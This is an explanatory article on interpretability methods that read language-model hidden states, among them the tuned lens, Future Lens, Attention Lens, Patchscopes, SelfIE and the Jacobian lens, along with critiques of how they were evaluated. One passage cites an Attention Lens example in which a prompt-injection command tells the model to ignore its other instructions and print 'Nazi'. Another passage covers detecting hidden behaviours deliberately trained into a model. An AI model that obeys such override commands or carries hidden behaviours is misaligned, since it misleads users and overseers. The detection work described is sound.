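# Extensions of the logit lens: Future Lens, Attention Lens, Patchscopes and self-interpretation of hidden states

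## The logit lens and the methods built on it

The logit lens is a technique for reading the intermediate states of a language model. A language model processes text through many layers and predicts the next word only after the last one. The logit lens takes the vector from an earlier layer, feeds it straight into the model's output stage, and gets back a ranking of possible next words, as if the computation had ended there. Researchers have extended the technique since 2023. Some of the newer methods predict words further ahead, one reads single components inside a layer, and others insert the vector into a second prompt so that a model describes it in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are easier to read than rankings but harder to check, because a language model can write a fluent description whether or not the vector supports it.

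The logit lens and its extensions are applied to transformers, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads compute how much weight each position in the text should give to each earlier position, and carry information between positions according to those weights. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Its value for one token after one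 layer is a *hidden state* (some papers say "activation" or "embedding"). After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens applies these last operations to a hidden state h from any layer:

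softmax(W_U norm(h))

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the rankings converge fairly steadily on the model's final answer. The method can work because each layer adds to the hidden state h. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the model's output as a function of h plus everything the later layers add to it; the logit lens sets those additions to zero. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, describes the ranking as what the model would output if it had to answer at that layer. It also warns that the top token at layer 10 may not stay on top in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never rank high. The ranking therefore shows what an observer can read from the state, which may differ from how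 the model uses it.

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary value for the missing additions. If the later layers always add roughly the same thing, leaving it out pushes the result off course, and the coordinates in which the model represents a feature may also drift from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore put a learned affine map (a matrix A and an offset b, one pair per layer) in front of the same formula:

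softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

To train this map, called the tuned lens, they keep the model frozen and adjust A and b to minimize the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the lens's output and the model's final output. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next word, training does not reward the map for learning things that the model has not learned. In some models, the tuned lens is a large improvement over the logit lens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the tuned lens removes most of this bias. At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar method in *Jump to Conclusions*, a linear map fitted by least squares to reproduce the final hidden state itself.

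The plain logit lens mostly returns noise in early layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21, and on two other models its top token was often the input token. Yom Din and colleagues give an example from BERT, a model that fills in blanks. For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", the unmapped state at layer 12 of 24 decodes to "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors", while their linear map turns the same state into "2009", "2008" and "2010". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the early top tokens come mainly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Uninformative readings would tend to fall there, because most of the vocabulary is there. Anthropic describes the same problem with early layers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a further correction, the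 Jacobian lens.

A learned map reduces the noise, but two other limits remain. First, the output is still a ranking of single tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a word like "photoperiodism" may span several tokens, and a reader who finds only "photo" in the list cannot tell which concept it belongs to. Second, these lenses only predict the next token. The hidden state at "States" in a sentence about the United States may well encode which country the sentence is about, but the country's name is an unlikely next word, so a ranking of next words will not show it.

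### Patching and the Patchscopes scheme

An older technique, *patching*, gets around both limits. It replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run and then lets the computation continue. Researchers had used it mostly to find which layers and positions matter for a model's answer. If inserting a state from run A into run B moves B's output towards A's answer, then that layer and position matter for the answer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses patching to read hidden states, by choosing the second prompt so that its natural continuation puts the content of the inserted state into words.

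Their scheme has an inspected side and a reading side, which the paper calls "source" and "target". The inspected side consists of a prompt, a position, a model and a layer, which together specify the hidden state h. The reading side consists of a prompt, a position, a mapping function f, a model and a layer, which specify where h goes. The reading model processes its prompt up to the chosen layer, f(h) replaces the state at the chosen position, and the remaining layers run as usual. The two models may be the same, and f may be the identity, which leaves h unchanged.

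One of their experiments asks whether the state at "States" gives access to the largest city of the United States. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, it goes like this:

1. Run GPT-J on a sentence that mentions the United States.
2. Save the hidden state at the token "States" after some layer, say the tenth. By then the attention heads have had several layers in which to bring in information from "United", so the vector can stand for the country and not just for states in general.
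3. Start a second run of GPT-J on the prompt "The largest city in x". The "x" is a placeholder, and in the lower layers the model computes an ordinary vector for it.
4. At the chosen layer, overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved one.
5. Let the remaining layers run and let the model generate up to 20 tokens. The reading counts as correct if "New York City" appears among them.

This method requires no training, and you can ask about the currency instead by rewriting the reading prompt. However, the patch in step 4 changes the vector at "x" only from the chosen layer upwards. Below that layer, the model still has its vectors for the letter x, which can affect later tokens through attention. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. They asked Vicuna 13B to describe "Paris Hilton" from successive layers, patching each state in at the layer it came from. The model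 first described a kind of pasta, then Hilton Hotels, and then the right person by layer 6. From layer 7 on, the answers described a variable called x.

Earlier lenses are special cases of Patchscopes. Inserting an unchanged state at the last layer gives the logit lens, because only normalization and unembedding remain, and the wording of the reading prompt has no effect. Using an affine map for f gives the tuned lens. Two methods from other groups also fit the framework. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) inserts the state at the end of an unrelated prompt and looks for the tokens that the model would have produced several steps later. *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) inserts the state where a user's message would stand and has the model summarize the "message".

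| Method | Reading prompt | Position | Mapping function | Reading model | Layer of insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | any (no effect) | any | identity | same model | last |
| Tuned lens | any (no effect) | any | learned affine map | same model | last |
| Future Lens | generic phrase, or learned prompt | last token | identity | same model | same as source layer |
| Patchscope for attributes | "The largest city in x" | "x" | identity | same model | every layer, in turn |
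| SelfIE | five placeholders, then "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" | all five placeholders | identity | same model | layer 3 |

The table differs from the original account in one cell. Ghandeharioun and colleagues list a linear mapping function for Future Lens, but Pal and colleagues used linear maps only in separate variants that have no reading prompt. In the prompt variants, they transplanted the state unchanged. The "tuned lens" that Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran as a baseline is an affine map fitted by least squares to the final hidden state, so it is closer to the method of Yom Din and colleagues than to the original tuned lens, which was trained with a KL loss. Every row has the same entry for the reading model, but other choices are possible. The Patchscopes experiments also patch states from Vicuna 7B into the larger Vicuna 13B, with a learned map between the two.

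The table omits *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) because it reads the output of a single attention head, one of the many contributions that a layer adds to the residual stream, whereas every method in the table reads the whole state. It also trains a separate map to the vocabulary for each head instead of using the model's own unembedding matrix, as the methods in the table do. A successor called OmniLens, which Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, is closer to those methods because it uses one family of lenses for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs.

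The inserted vector is by construction the only information the second run receives from the source prompt. It may already hold much of the prompt's content, though, because the attention heads in all the earlier layers could gather it.

There is no such guarantee for the reading run, which can add knowledge of its own. Suppose the state at "States" carries the country's identity but nothing about its cities. The layers above the patch can still supply "New York" from what GPT-J learned in training, just as they would for a prompt that named the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the later computation can decode the answer from the state, not that the state stores it.

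How much a reading run can add depends on the layer where the state is patched in. At the last layer, no computation is left to recall a fact, so the logit lens adds nothing, and the tuned lens adds at most what its affine map learned in training. SelfIE inserts the state at layer 3, so nearly the whole model still runs. Chen and colleagues noticed in their own results that when a state yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", it may have encoded the whole statement or only the mountain, with the model adding the rest as ordinary continuation. They score each word by how much the insertion raises its probability, which at least identifies the words that depend little on the state.

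If the reading model outputs nothing or nonsense, that is also only weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information. Pal and colleagues observe that the information may be present but less prominent than a given prompt requires, so they trained a prompt to extract it. Barez and colleagues add that an ordinary pretrained model never learned to process vectors from elsewhere inserted into the middle of a prompt, and that a patch can push the model's internal states outside the range it handles well.

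### Tests and metrics

Researchers have tested these methods by comparing a reading with the inspected model's own predictions and by checking whether the reading recovers an answer known in advance, such as a country's largest city. They have also run controls to find out whether the reading model could have produced the same description without the hidden state.

Two standard metrics compare a method's predictions with the model's own. Pal and colleagues and Ghandeharioun and colleagues both take them from Yom Din and colleagues. *Precision@1* is the share of cases in which the method's top token is also the model's top token. The looser precision@k counts a hit whenever the method's top token is among the model's k most probable tokens. *Surprisal* is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the method's top token, so lower is better.

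Precision@1 counts both near misses and very unlikely predictions as misses, but surprisal separates them. If the model gives "York" a probability of 0.6 and "Orleans" 0.3 after "New", a lens that ranks "Orleans" first misses on precision@1, with a surprisal of only about 1.2 (in natural logarithms). A lens whose top word has a probability of one in a million also misses, but its surprisal is nearly 14. Surprisal reaches zero only when the model is certain, so even a lens that correctly predicts "York" has a surprisal of about 0.5 here. This makes raw surprisal hard to compare across models or texts.

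## Tests against the model's own predictions

Researchers can test a lens against the model's own output, which they can collect on any text without labelling it. In the simplest test, the lens receives a state from an intermediate layer and has to identify the next token that the model will predict after its last layer. In harder tests, the lens has to identify tokens further ahead, or it receives the output of a single attention head instead of the whole state.

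### The next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues designed a Patchscope called token identity for the simplest test. Its reading prompt lists random tokens, each repeated after an arrow ("tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2"), and ends halfway through the last pair. They replace the hidden state at the final token with the one they want to read, inserting it at the layer it came from, and take the model's next-token prediction as the reading. The repetitions should push the model to output whatever token the inserted state represents.

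Patchscopes compared its token identity prompt with the logit lens and a learned affine map on 2,000 samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, using LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. From about layer 10 upward, the prompt had better precision@1 and surprisal than both alternatives in every model. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22 (presumably a relative figure, so nearly double). In the first ten layers, the prompt did about as well as the logit lens, and the affine map did slightly better than both. The choice of random tokens in the prompt matters little, since five other lists gave similar results on LLaMA2, at least in the upper layers. A prompt with one token and padding did worse overall, so the repetition pattern helps.

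The margin over the affine map probably overstates the margin over a real tuned lens. The map was fit to the final hidden state by least squares, which penalizes errors equally in every direction of the vector, including directions that hardly affect the output, whereas precision@1 and surprisal depend only on the output. The map was also trained on only 10,000 examples. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so the regression fits 4,097 coefficients for each number it predicts. With about 2.4 examples per coefficient, overfitting is a real concern.

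Like other Patchscopes, token identity can also use the model's remaining layers, which the two lenses skip. For example, a state taken from layer 20 of GPT-J passes through the same eight layers as in the original run, but the attention heads in those layers attend to a list of repeated tokens instead of the original text. A correct reading shows that the model no longer needed the original text after layer 20. The last eight layers may still have computed the word, however, so a method that predicts the output well can still describe the intermediate steps poorly.

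### Later tokens

Future Lens extends the test to tokens after the next one. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain information about "York" and "City". Pal and colleagues tried four ways of getting it out, separately for each of GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. A linear map takes the state at "in" directly to a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. Each distance has its own map, so one map predicts "York" and another predicts "City".
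2. A second kind of linear map takes the state at "in" to the final-layer state one position later, from which GPT-J would predict "York". GPT-J's own output stage then decodes the result.
3. A fixed prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", receives the state at its last token, and GPT-J continues from there.
4. A learned prompt works the same way, but consists of ten trained vectors instead of words. With GPT-J frozen, training adjusts these vectors until the output after the transplant matches the output of the original run, as measured by KL divergence.

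The linear maps were trained on 100,000 tokens from the Pile, and the learned prompts on 10,000 of those. Another 1,000 tokens formed the test set. All the tokens came from positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. GPT-J was also trained on the Pile, so it may have memorized some of the passages. Both facts make the continuations easier to predict than those of arbitrary new text.

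The learned prompt did best, with just over 48% precision@1 on the token after next. A bigram model, which predicts from counts of adjacent token pairs, got 20.1%. The table gives the scores at layer 14, where the learned prompt peaks, split by the length of the last token in the original text.

| Method | Available when predicting "York" | After tokens under 4 characters | After longer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
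| Linear map to vocabulary | state at "in" | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| Linear map to later state | state at "in" | 24.9% | 24.4% |
| Fixed prompt | state at "in" and the token "New" | 21.8% | 18.0% |
| Learned prompt | state at "in" and the token "New" | 46.9% | 52.1% |

As the second column shows, the prompt methods receive tokens that the linear maps don't. Pal and colleagues aimed to predict later tokens from a single hidden state, but their equations for the two prompt methods append GPT-J's actual intervening tokens to the reading prompt. When the target is "York", the reading prompt includes "New", and when the target is the token after "City", it includes all of "New York City". A linear map has to predict "York" without being given "New". The prompted model only has to continue "New", with the transplanted state as a hint, and "York" is a common continuation anyway.

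The appended token probably doesn't explain the whole 48%, because the fixed prompts also receive it along with the state, and they do no better than the bigram model. But training may also have made the learned prompt generally push the model towards continuing ordinary Pile text, which a prompt like "The multi-tokens present here are" doesn't do. The result is good evidence that a middle-layer state helps to predict later tokens when the tokens in between are known. The linear maps, which get about 25%, are a better guide to how much the state predicts on its own.

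Accuracy also depends heavily on GPT-J's confidence in its next token. The learned prompt predicted 26% of the following tokens correctly when that confidence was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30 and 60%, 77% between 60 and 90%, and 95% above that. Pal and colleagues suggest that users can generally trust the forecasts when the model is confident. That seems fair as practical advice, but a simple predictor should also do well on stock phrases and boilerplate, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden state contributes without a bigram score for each confidence group. Long names do not drive the result. On multi-token named entities, the best method got 44%, 42% and 37% at one, two and three tokens past the next, similar to or slightly below its usual accuracy.

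For the immediate next token, accuracy peaks at the last layer, while for later tokens, accuracy with the learned prompt peaks in the middle layers. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers encode the later tokens. But the method would produce a decline in the late layers whatever they encode. If the next two tokens are "New York", the model predicts "York" at the position of "New", and the transplanted state can affect that position only through attention in the layers above the transplant. A state transplanted at the last layer has no layers above it, so it can't affect the prediction of "York".

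### How far ahead newer models' states predict

The original experiments used only GPT-J, a 2021 model. Two 2026 studies train similar lenses on newer models without supplying the intervening tokens.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, study the choice between "a" and "an", which requires information about how the following word begins. They train a linear map from the state just before the article to the final state one position later, much like the second method above, but with a KL loss on the output distribution. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the word after the article was among the map's top five tokens in about 90% of cases at the best layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 81.8%, against 45.1% when they replaced the article with a randomly chosen word. These scores are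 not comparable with the 48% for GPT-J, because a top-five criterion is looser and the test kept only cases where the model's first choice was right for both words. They do confirm that a single state in a newer model can predict the token after the next. The predictions are most accurate in the late layers, which fits the suspicion that the mid-layer peak in GPT-J comes partly from the transplant.

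Longer forecasts are much less accurate. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) study chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Their Tele-Lens takes a hidden state, adds a learned vector for the desired distance, passes the sum through a small trained network and decodes the result with the model's own output matrix. They tested distances of up to eight tokens on 12 kinds of task. In a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks, top-five accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens. It stayed high further ahead only on tasks with formulaic reasoning, such as counting digits one by one. Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, scored much lower throughout.

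The lens was no better at predicting the final answer. In one task, the model has to determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probability the lens gave to the answer stayed around 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.97. On easier knowledge questions, the lens could roughly predict the answer from early states, but less accurately than the model could answer directly without reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the horizon "myopic", but it may vary with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports short horizons in models trained on formal grammars and longer ones in models trained to find paths through a graph.

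When later text can be predicted from hidden states, this may also be due more to the text than to the model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this that Future Lens lacks. Four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories, and another model marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. Probes on the hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the base rates did. But a predictor that used only a separate model's embeddings of the text so far did nearly as well. The hidden states significantly outperformed both main text-only predictors only for the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision (a score between 0 and 1 for how well a classifier ranks true cases above false ones), and a stronger text-only predictor could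 reduce that advantage.

### Whether the model uses the forecast

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that studies like Future Lens cannot show that a model plans, though they note that Pal and colleagues never used the word "planning". If a model writes "0, 2, 4, 6", a probe could predict many of the later tokens, but the model doesn't need to plan any of them. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also to write a context that leads up to it.

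They tested this on Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" follows. Of the five models they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an". They found features inside the models that represent "accountant". Setting these to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five when a model had failed made it more likely. The features worked mostly through other features that promote "an", so their effect was not just due to a chance similarity between the vectors for "accountant" and "an".

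Kim and Lee also tried to change the forecast. They found the direction that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound, used their map to carry it back to the state before the article, and shifted the state along it. At the best layers this flipped the article in roughly 84 to 90% of cases, even in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kim and Lee kept only sentences where the model already had the article and the next word right, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the poor performance of small Qwen-3 models. The flips also occur only in the last layers, later than the forecast first appears. The model may have largely chosen the article by then, so the intervention could be changing that choice directly instead of the forecast behind it.

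Rhymes require looking further ahead, and they show more clearly that models don't always use the information a probe can decode. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models as they completed couplets. At the end of the first line, the probes could decode information about the coming rhyme, and more so in larger models. But patching the states at that position showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. Patching had almost no effect on the other models, which kept drawing on the rhyme word in the first line. Hanna and Ameisen also tested couplets. When they steered the larger Qwen3 models towards a new rhyme, the last word changed in about 40% of cases, but the words before it did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones had.

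Other studies find more evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds some planning for rhymes and answers even in the smallest models it tests, though it is weaker there. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a model writing a function to find the largest number. While the model was writing "digits", a feature already promoted "sort", which came shortly after. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different solution that didn't sort. So some models use information about later tokens, but a successful Future Lens reading is weak evidence that a given model does so on a given text.

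### Single attention heads

Attention Lens uses the model's output as a training target, but Sakarvadia and colleagues did not measure how well its readings agree with that output. The map for each head is a matrix L, applied to the head's output vector a. Training minimizes

D_KL(softmax(L a) ‖ model's final output)

so each lens tries to predict the final output from the contribution of one head. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 lenses. Each has about 38 million parameters, for a total of about 5.5 billion, or more than thirty times as many as the model itself. Training took about 1,200 GPU-hours per layer, so over 14,000 in all.

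The evidence consists of examples. In one, GPT-2 Small completes "The first Black president of the United States was a member of the" with "Ku Klux Klan". The lens for head 8 in layer 9 lists "Confederacy" and "Confederate" among its top 50 tokens, and Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest investigating this head as a source of racial bias. Another example uses the same head to detect a malicious prompt. On a harmless request to correct a sentence, the lens returns mostly punctuation and words like "and", "a" and "in". When the request also includes a command to ignore other instructions and print "Nazi", the lens's list includes "Nazi", "Reich" and "Holocaust".

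But that prompt already contains the word "Nazi", so a head that attends to it could produce this list whether or not the head helps the attack succeed. The harmless list isn't very informative either. Its tokens are among the most common in English, and a lens trained to match the model's output would predict such tokens if the head's output contained no useful information.

Sakarvadia and colleagues themselves doubt the objective. They suspect that attention heads mainly retrieve information relevant to the input, in which case a lens should learn how a head's output relates to the input rather than to the final prediction. They left this alternative to future work, along with a quantitative test of whether the readings reflect a head's causal effect. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) presents the tool again with the same model and examples, still without the quantitative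 test.

A method other than Attention Lens gives better evidence that heads specialize. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who look for the small set of vocabulary directions that best accounts for a head's outputs. In Mistral-7B, they found heads for topics such as politics, nationality and numbers. Basile and colleagues then checked the labels by intervening on the heads. Removing the heads labelled with countries hurt performance on geography questions but not on other categories. In a model that describes images, reversing the sign of the "colour" heads' output made the descriptions omit colours. Kadem and Zheng caution that one head can serve several functions, and that removing a head may put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Because the method doesn't train a lens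 for each head, its success supports the idea that heads specialize but doesn't show that Attention Lens identifies specialized heads correctly.

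## Tests against answers known in advance

A lens can predict a model's output well and still miss the steps that led to it. To test for those steps, researchers use inputs for which they know in advance what a hidden state should contain, such as the unstated middle step of a two-step question, and check whether the lens's reading includes it. These tests rank the lenses very differently from tests against the model's own output, but their scoring rules are often lenient.

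### Unspoken intermediate steps

A model presumably has to identify the spider before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic use prompts like this to compare the logit lens and the tuned lens with their Jacobian lens.

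Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before decoding it, but the matrix comes from the model's derivatives instead of from training. A tiny change to the state at layer ℓ and token t shifts the final-layer states at t and at every later token t′. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these shifts to first order. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

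J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

The reading is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

When J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Averaging should preserve what a direction generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and cancel out effects specific to one context. The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow a given state. If a state that encodes a question about the color of Mars usually leads to "red", training rewards the tuned lens for returning "red" from that state. A derivative measures only the effect of a small change to the state, so it picks up less of what the later layers compute.

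One of the test prompts has this structure. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens's top token changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as the layers go up. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the depth onwards and ranks "Mars" lower.

Gurnee and colleagues then scored the lenses on six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and typos. The intermediate concept was a single-token word that differed from the predicted output and did not appear in the input. A lens counted as recovering the word at k if the word was among its top k tokens at any layer, and the final score combines the results for many values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the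 logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token at the tested position is a full stop or a line break.

The any-layer rule makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, because a lens applied to 25 layers can produce up to 250 guesses at k = 10. All three lenses have the same limit, but the tuned lens uses much of it repeating the final answer at layer after layer.

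The order is almost reversed when the lenses are scored on agreement with the model's next token. The tuned lens agrees best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens agrees less than even the logit lens through most of the network. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's offset b, its early-layer readings became nearly identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's early advantage in Sonnet 4.5 therefore came from a fixed correction that doesn't depend on the hidden state.

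### Whether the model uses the intermediate step

A lens can show a word that the model doesn't use in its computation, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. Each lens associates every token with a direction in the residual stream. On the two-hop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

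They also swapped concepts in the model's hidden state. In the spider example, they exchanged the state's components along "spider" and "ant" and left the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other lenses' directions worked substantially less often.

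Such a swap could also succeed because the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps part of the answer. If so, swapping "8" for "6" directly should take effect at the same depth. The direct swap took effect later, by a median of about 17% of the model's layers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

Swaps fail more often on a wider range of questions. In 192 trials that replaced one concept with another, such as France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents, 76 produced the right new answer. Doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the reading before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

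Even a clear reading doesn't show that the model relies on the concept for its task. When Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top tokens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language, and made it name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The Jacobian lens can also miss information that the model is using. The model could break lines at the right width while no number appeared in the readings, yet the character count did appear when the model was asked for it.

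### How far the advantage extends

Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice, and find that it captures much of the same content in the layers where it works. In their experience, the tuned lens added nothing to the other two.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that he replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He finds the comparison of the lenses persuasive and would rather use the Jacobian lens than the logit lens, partly because it takes little compute. Ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to be enough to calculate the matrix.

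An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. However, the attempt scored the lenses on how highly they ranked the model's own next token, and the Jacobian lens also did badly on that kind of measure in Anthropic's tests. In the GPT-2 attempt, it also did poorly on tokens up to five positions further ahead, which is harder to explain because its matrix includes effects on later tokens. Distance may be part of the reason. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and conclude that it mostly reflects predictions over short horizons. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the attempt did not test unspoken intermediate steps, so it leaves open whether the Jacobian lens finds such steps in small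 models.

How much the correction helps depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. In one example, a text describes a boot hitting a "sphere" without using the word "ball" or naming the sport. In one model, the Jacobian lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returns punctuation fragments. In Huginn-0125, the logit lens already finds the right word throughout, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens only makes it stand out more.

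In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained known hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B and extracted directions from the resulting change in its weights. They then compared how highly the logit lens and the Jacobian lens ranked a word that names the behaviour. The Jacobian lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank combined over all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated words at many layers.

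The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better. It sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and weights the eight matrices so that the combined lens recovers known intermediate steps on a set of labelled tasks. A high score on similar tasks would therefore be weak evidence, but the hidden behaviours were unrelated to them. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and placed a target word in the top ten in 11 of them. When Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the two models' activations instead of their weights, both lenses gave mixed results.

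### Attributes of a named subject

All these lenses return single tokens. With a Patchscope, an experimenter can ask a specific question about a state, and the answer can be a phrase. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with facts such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive, using the same procedure as for the largest city of the United States. They kept only facts that GPT-J could produce from an ordinary text prompt, which left 1,453 cases in 12 tasks.

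The baseline was a probe trained at each layer, a logistic regression that picks one of the answers in its training data. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six tasks and the probe on one, with no significant difference on the other five. The table shows accuracy on the seven tasks with a significant difference, averaged over the layers that the states came from.

| Task | Patchscope | Probe |
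|---|---|---|
| Company CEO | 47.8% | 5.0% |
| Food from country | 63.8% | 5.1% |
| Country currency | 51.0% | 17.7% |
| Task done by tool | 48.1% | 10.1% |
| Outside color of fruit | 71.0% | 35.5% |
| Phase of substance | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| Superclass of object | 54.8% | 65.6% |

The scoring favored the Patchscope over the probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at every layer of the reading run in turn, and counted the Patchscope as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the 20 generated tokens for at least one of these layers. GPT-J has 28 layers, so the Patchscope had 28 attempts, compared with one for the probe. This matters most when there are few possible answers. A substance is usually solid, liquid or gas, and one of 28 short texts could easily mention the right phase by luck.

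When there are many possible answers, the probe is limited in a different way, because it can only return answers from its training data. Half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and few people run more than one company, so the right CEO will often be missing from that data. The probe's 5.0% is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-J's states contain the information. The Patchscope's 47.8% also has a simpler explanation than the state storing the CEO's name. GPT-J can recall the CEO once the state has identified the company, and a text-only baseline matches these attribute scores.

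The Patchscope consistently beat the probe on states from early layers, and nearly all the cases where it did worse involved states from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states shift towards predicting the next word, which makes the subject's attributes harder to access. Accuracy also fell when they inserted the state at a late layer of the reading run, probably because of contamination from the placeholder "x".

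### How a name takes shape across layers

A second Patchscope tests at which layer a model identifies whom a name refers to. The reading prompt contains three examples of a subject followed by a description ("Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor"), then the placeholder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales", took the hidden state of the last token, "Wales", and inserted it at the placeholder in the same layer it came from. With states from layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, and with the state from layer 3, a country in Europe. Layer 4 produced a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and layer 5 the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. At layer 6, the description named Diana, with the dates of her life and her marriage to Prince Charles.

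This is better evidence than the attribute scores. The reading prompt contains neither "Diana" nor "Princess", and the gradual change fits a model whose attention heads bring in earlier words one at a time. The dates and the marriage are weaker evidence, since Vicuna could add them once the state identified Diana.

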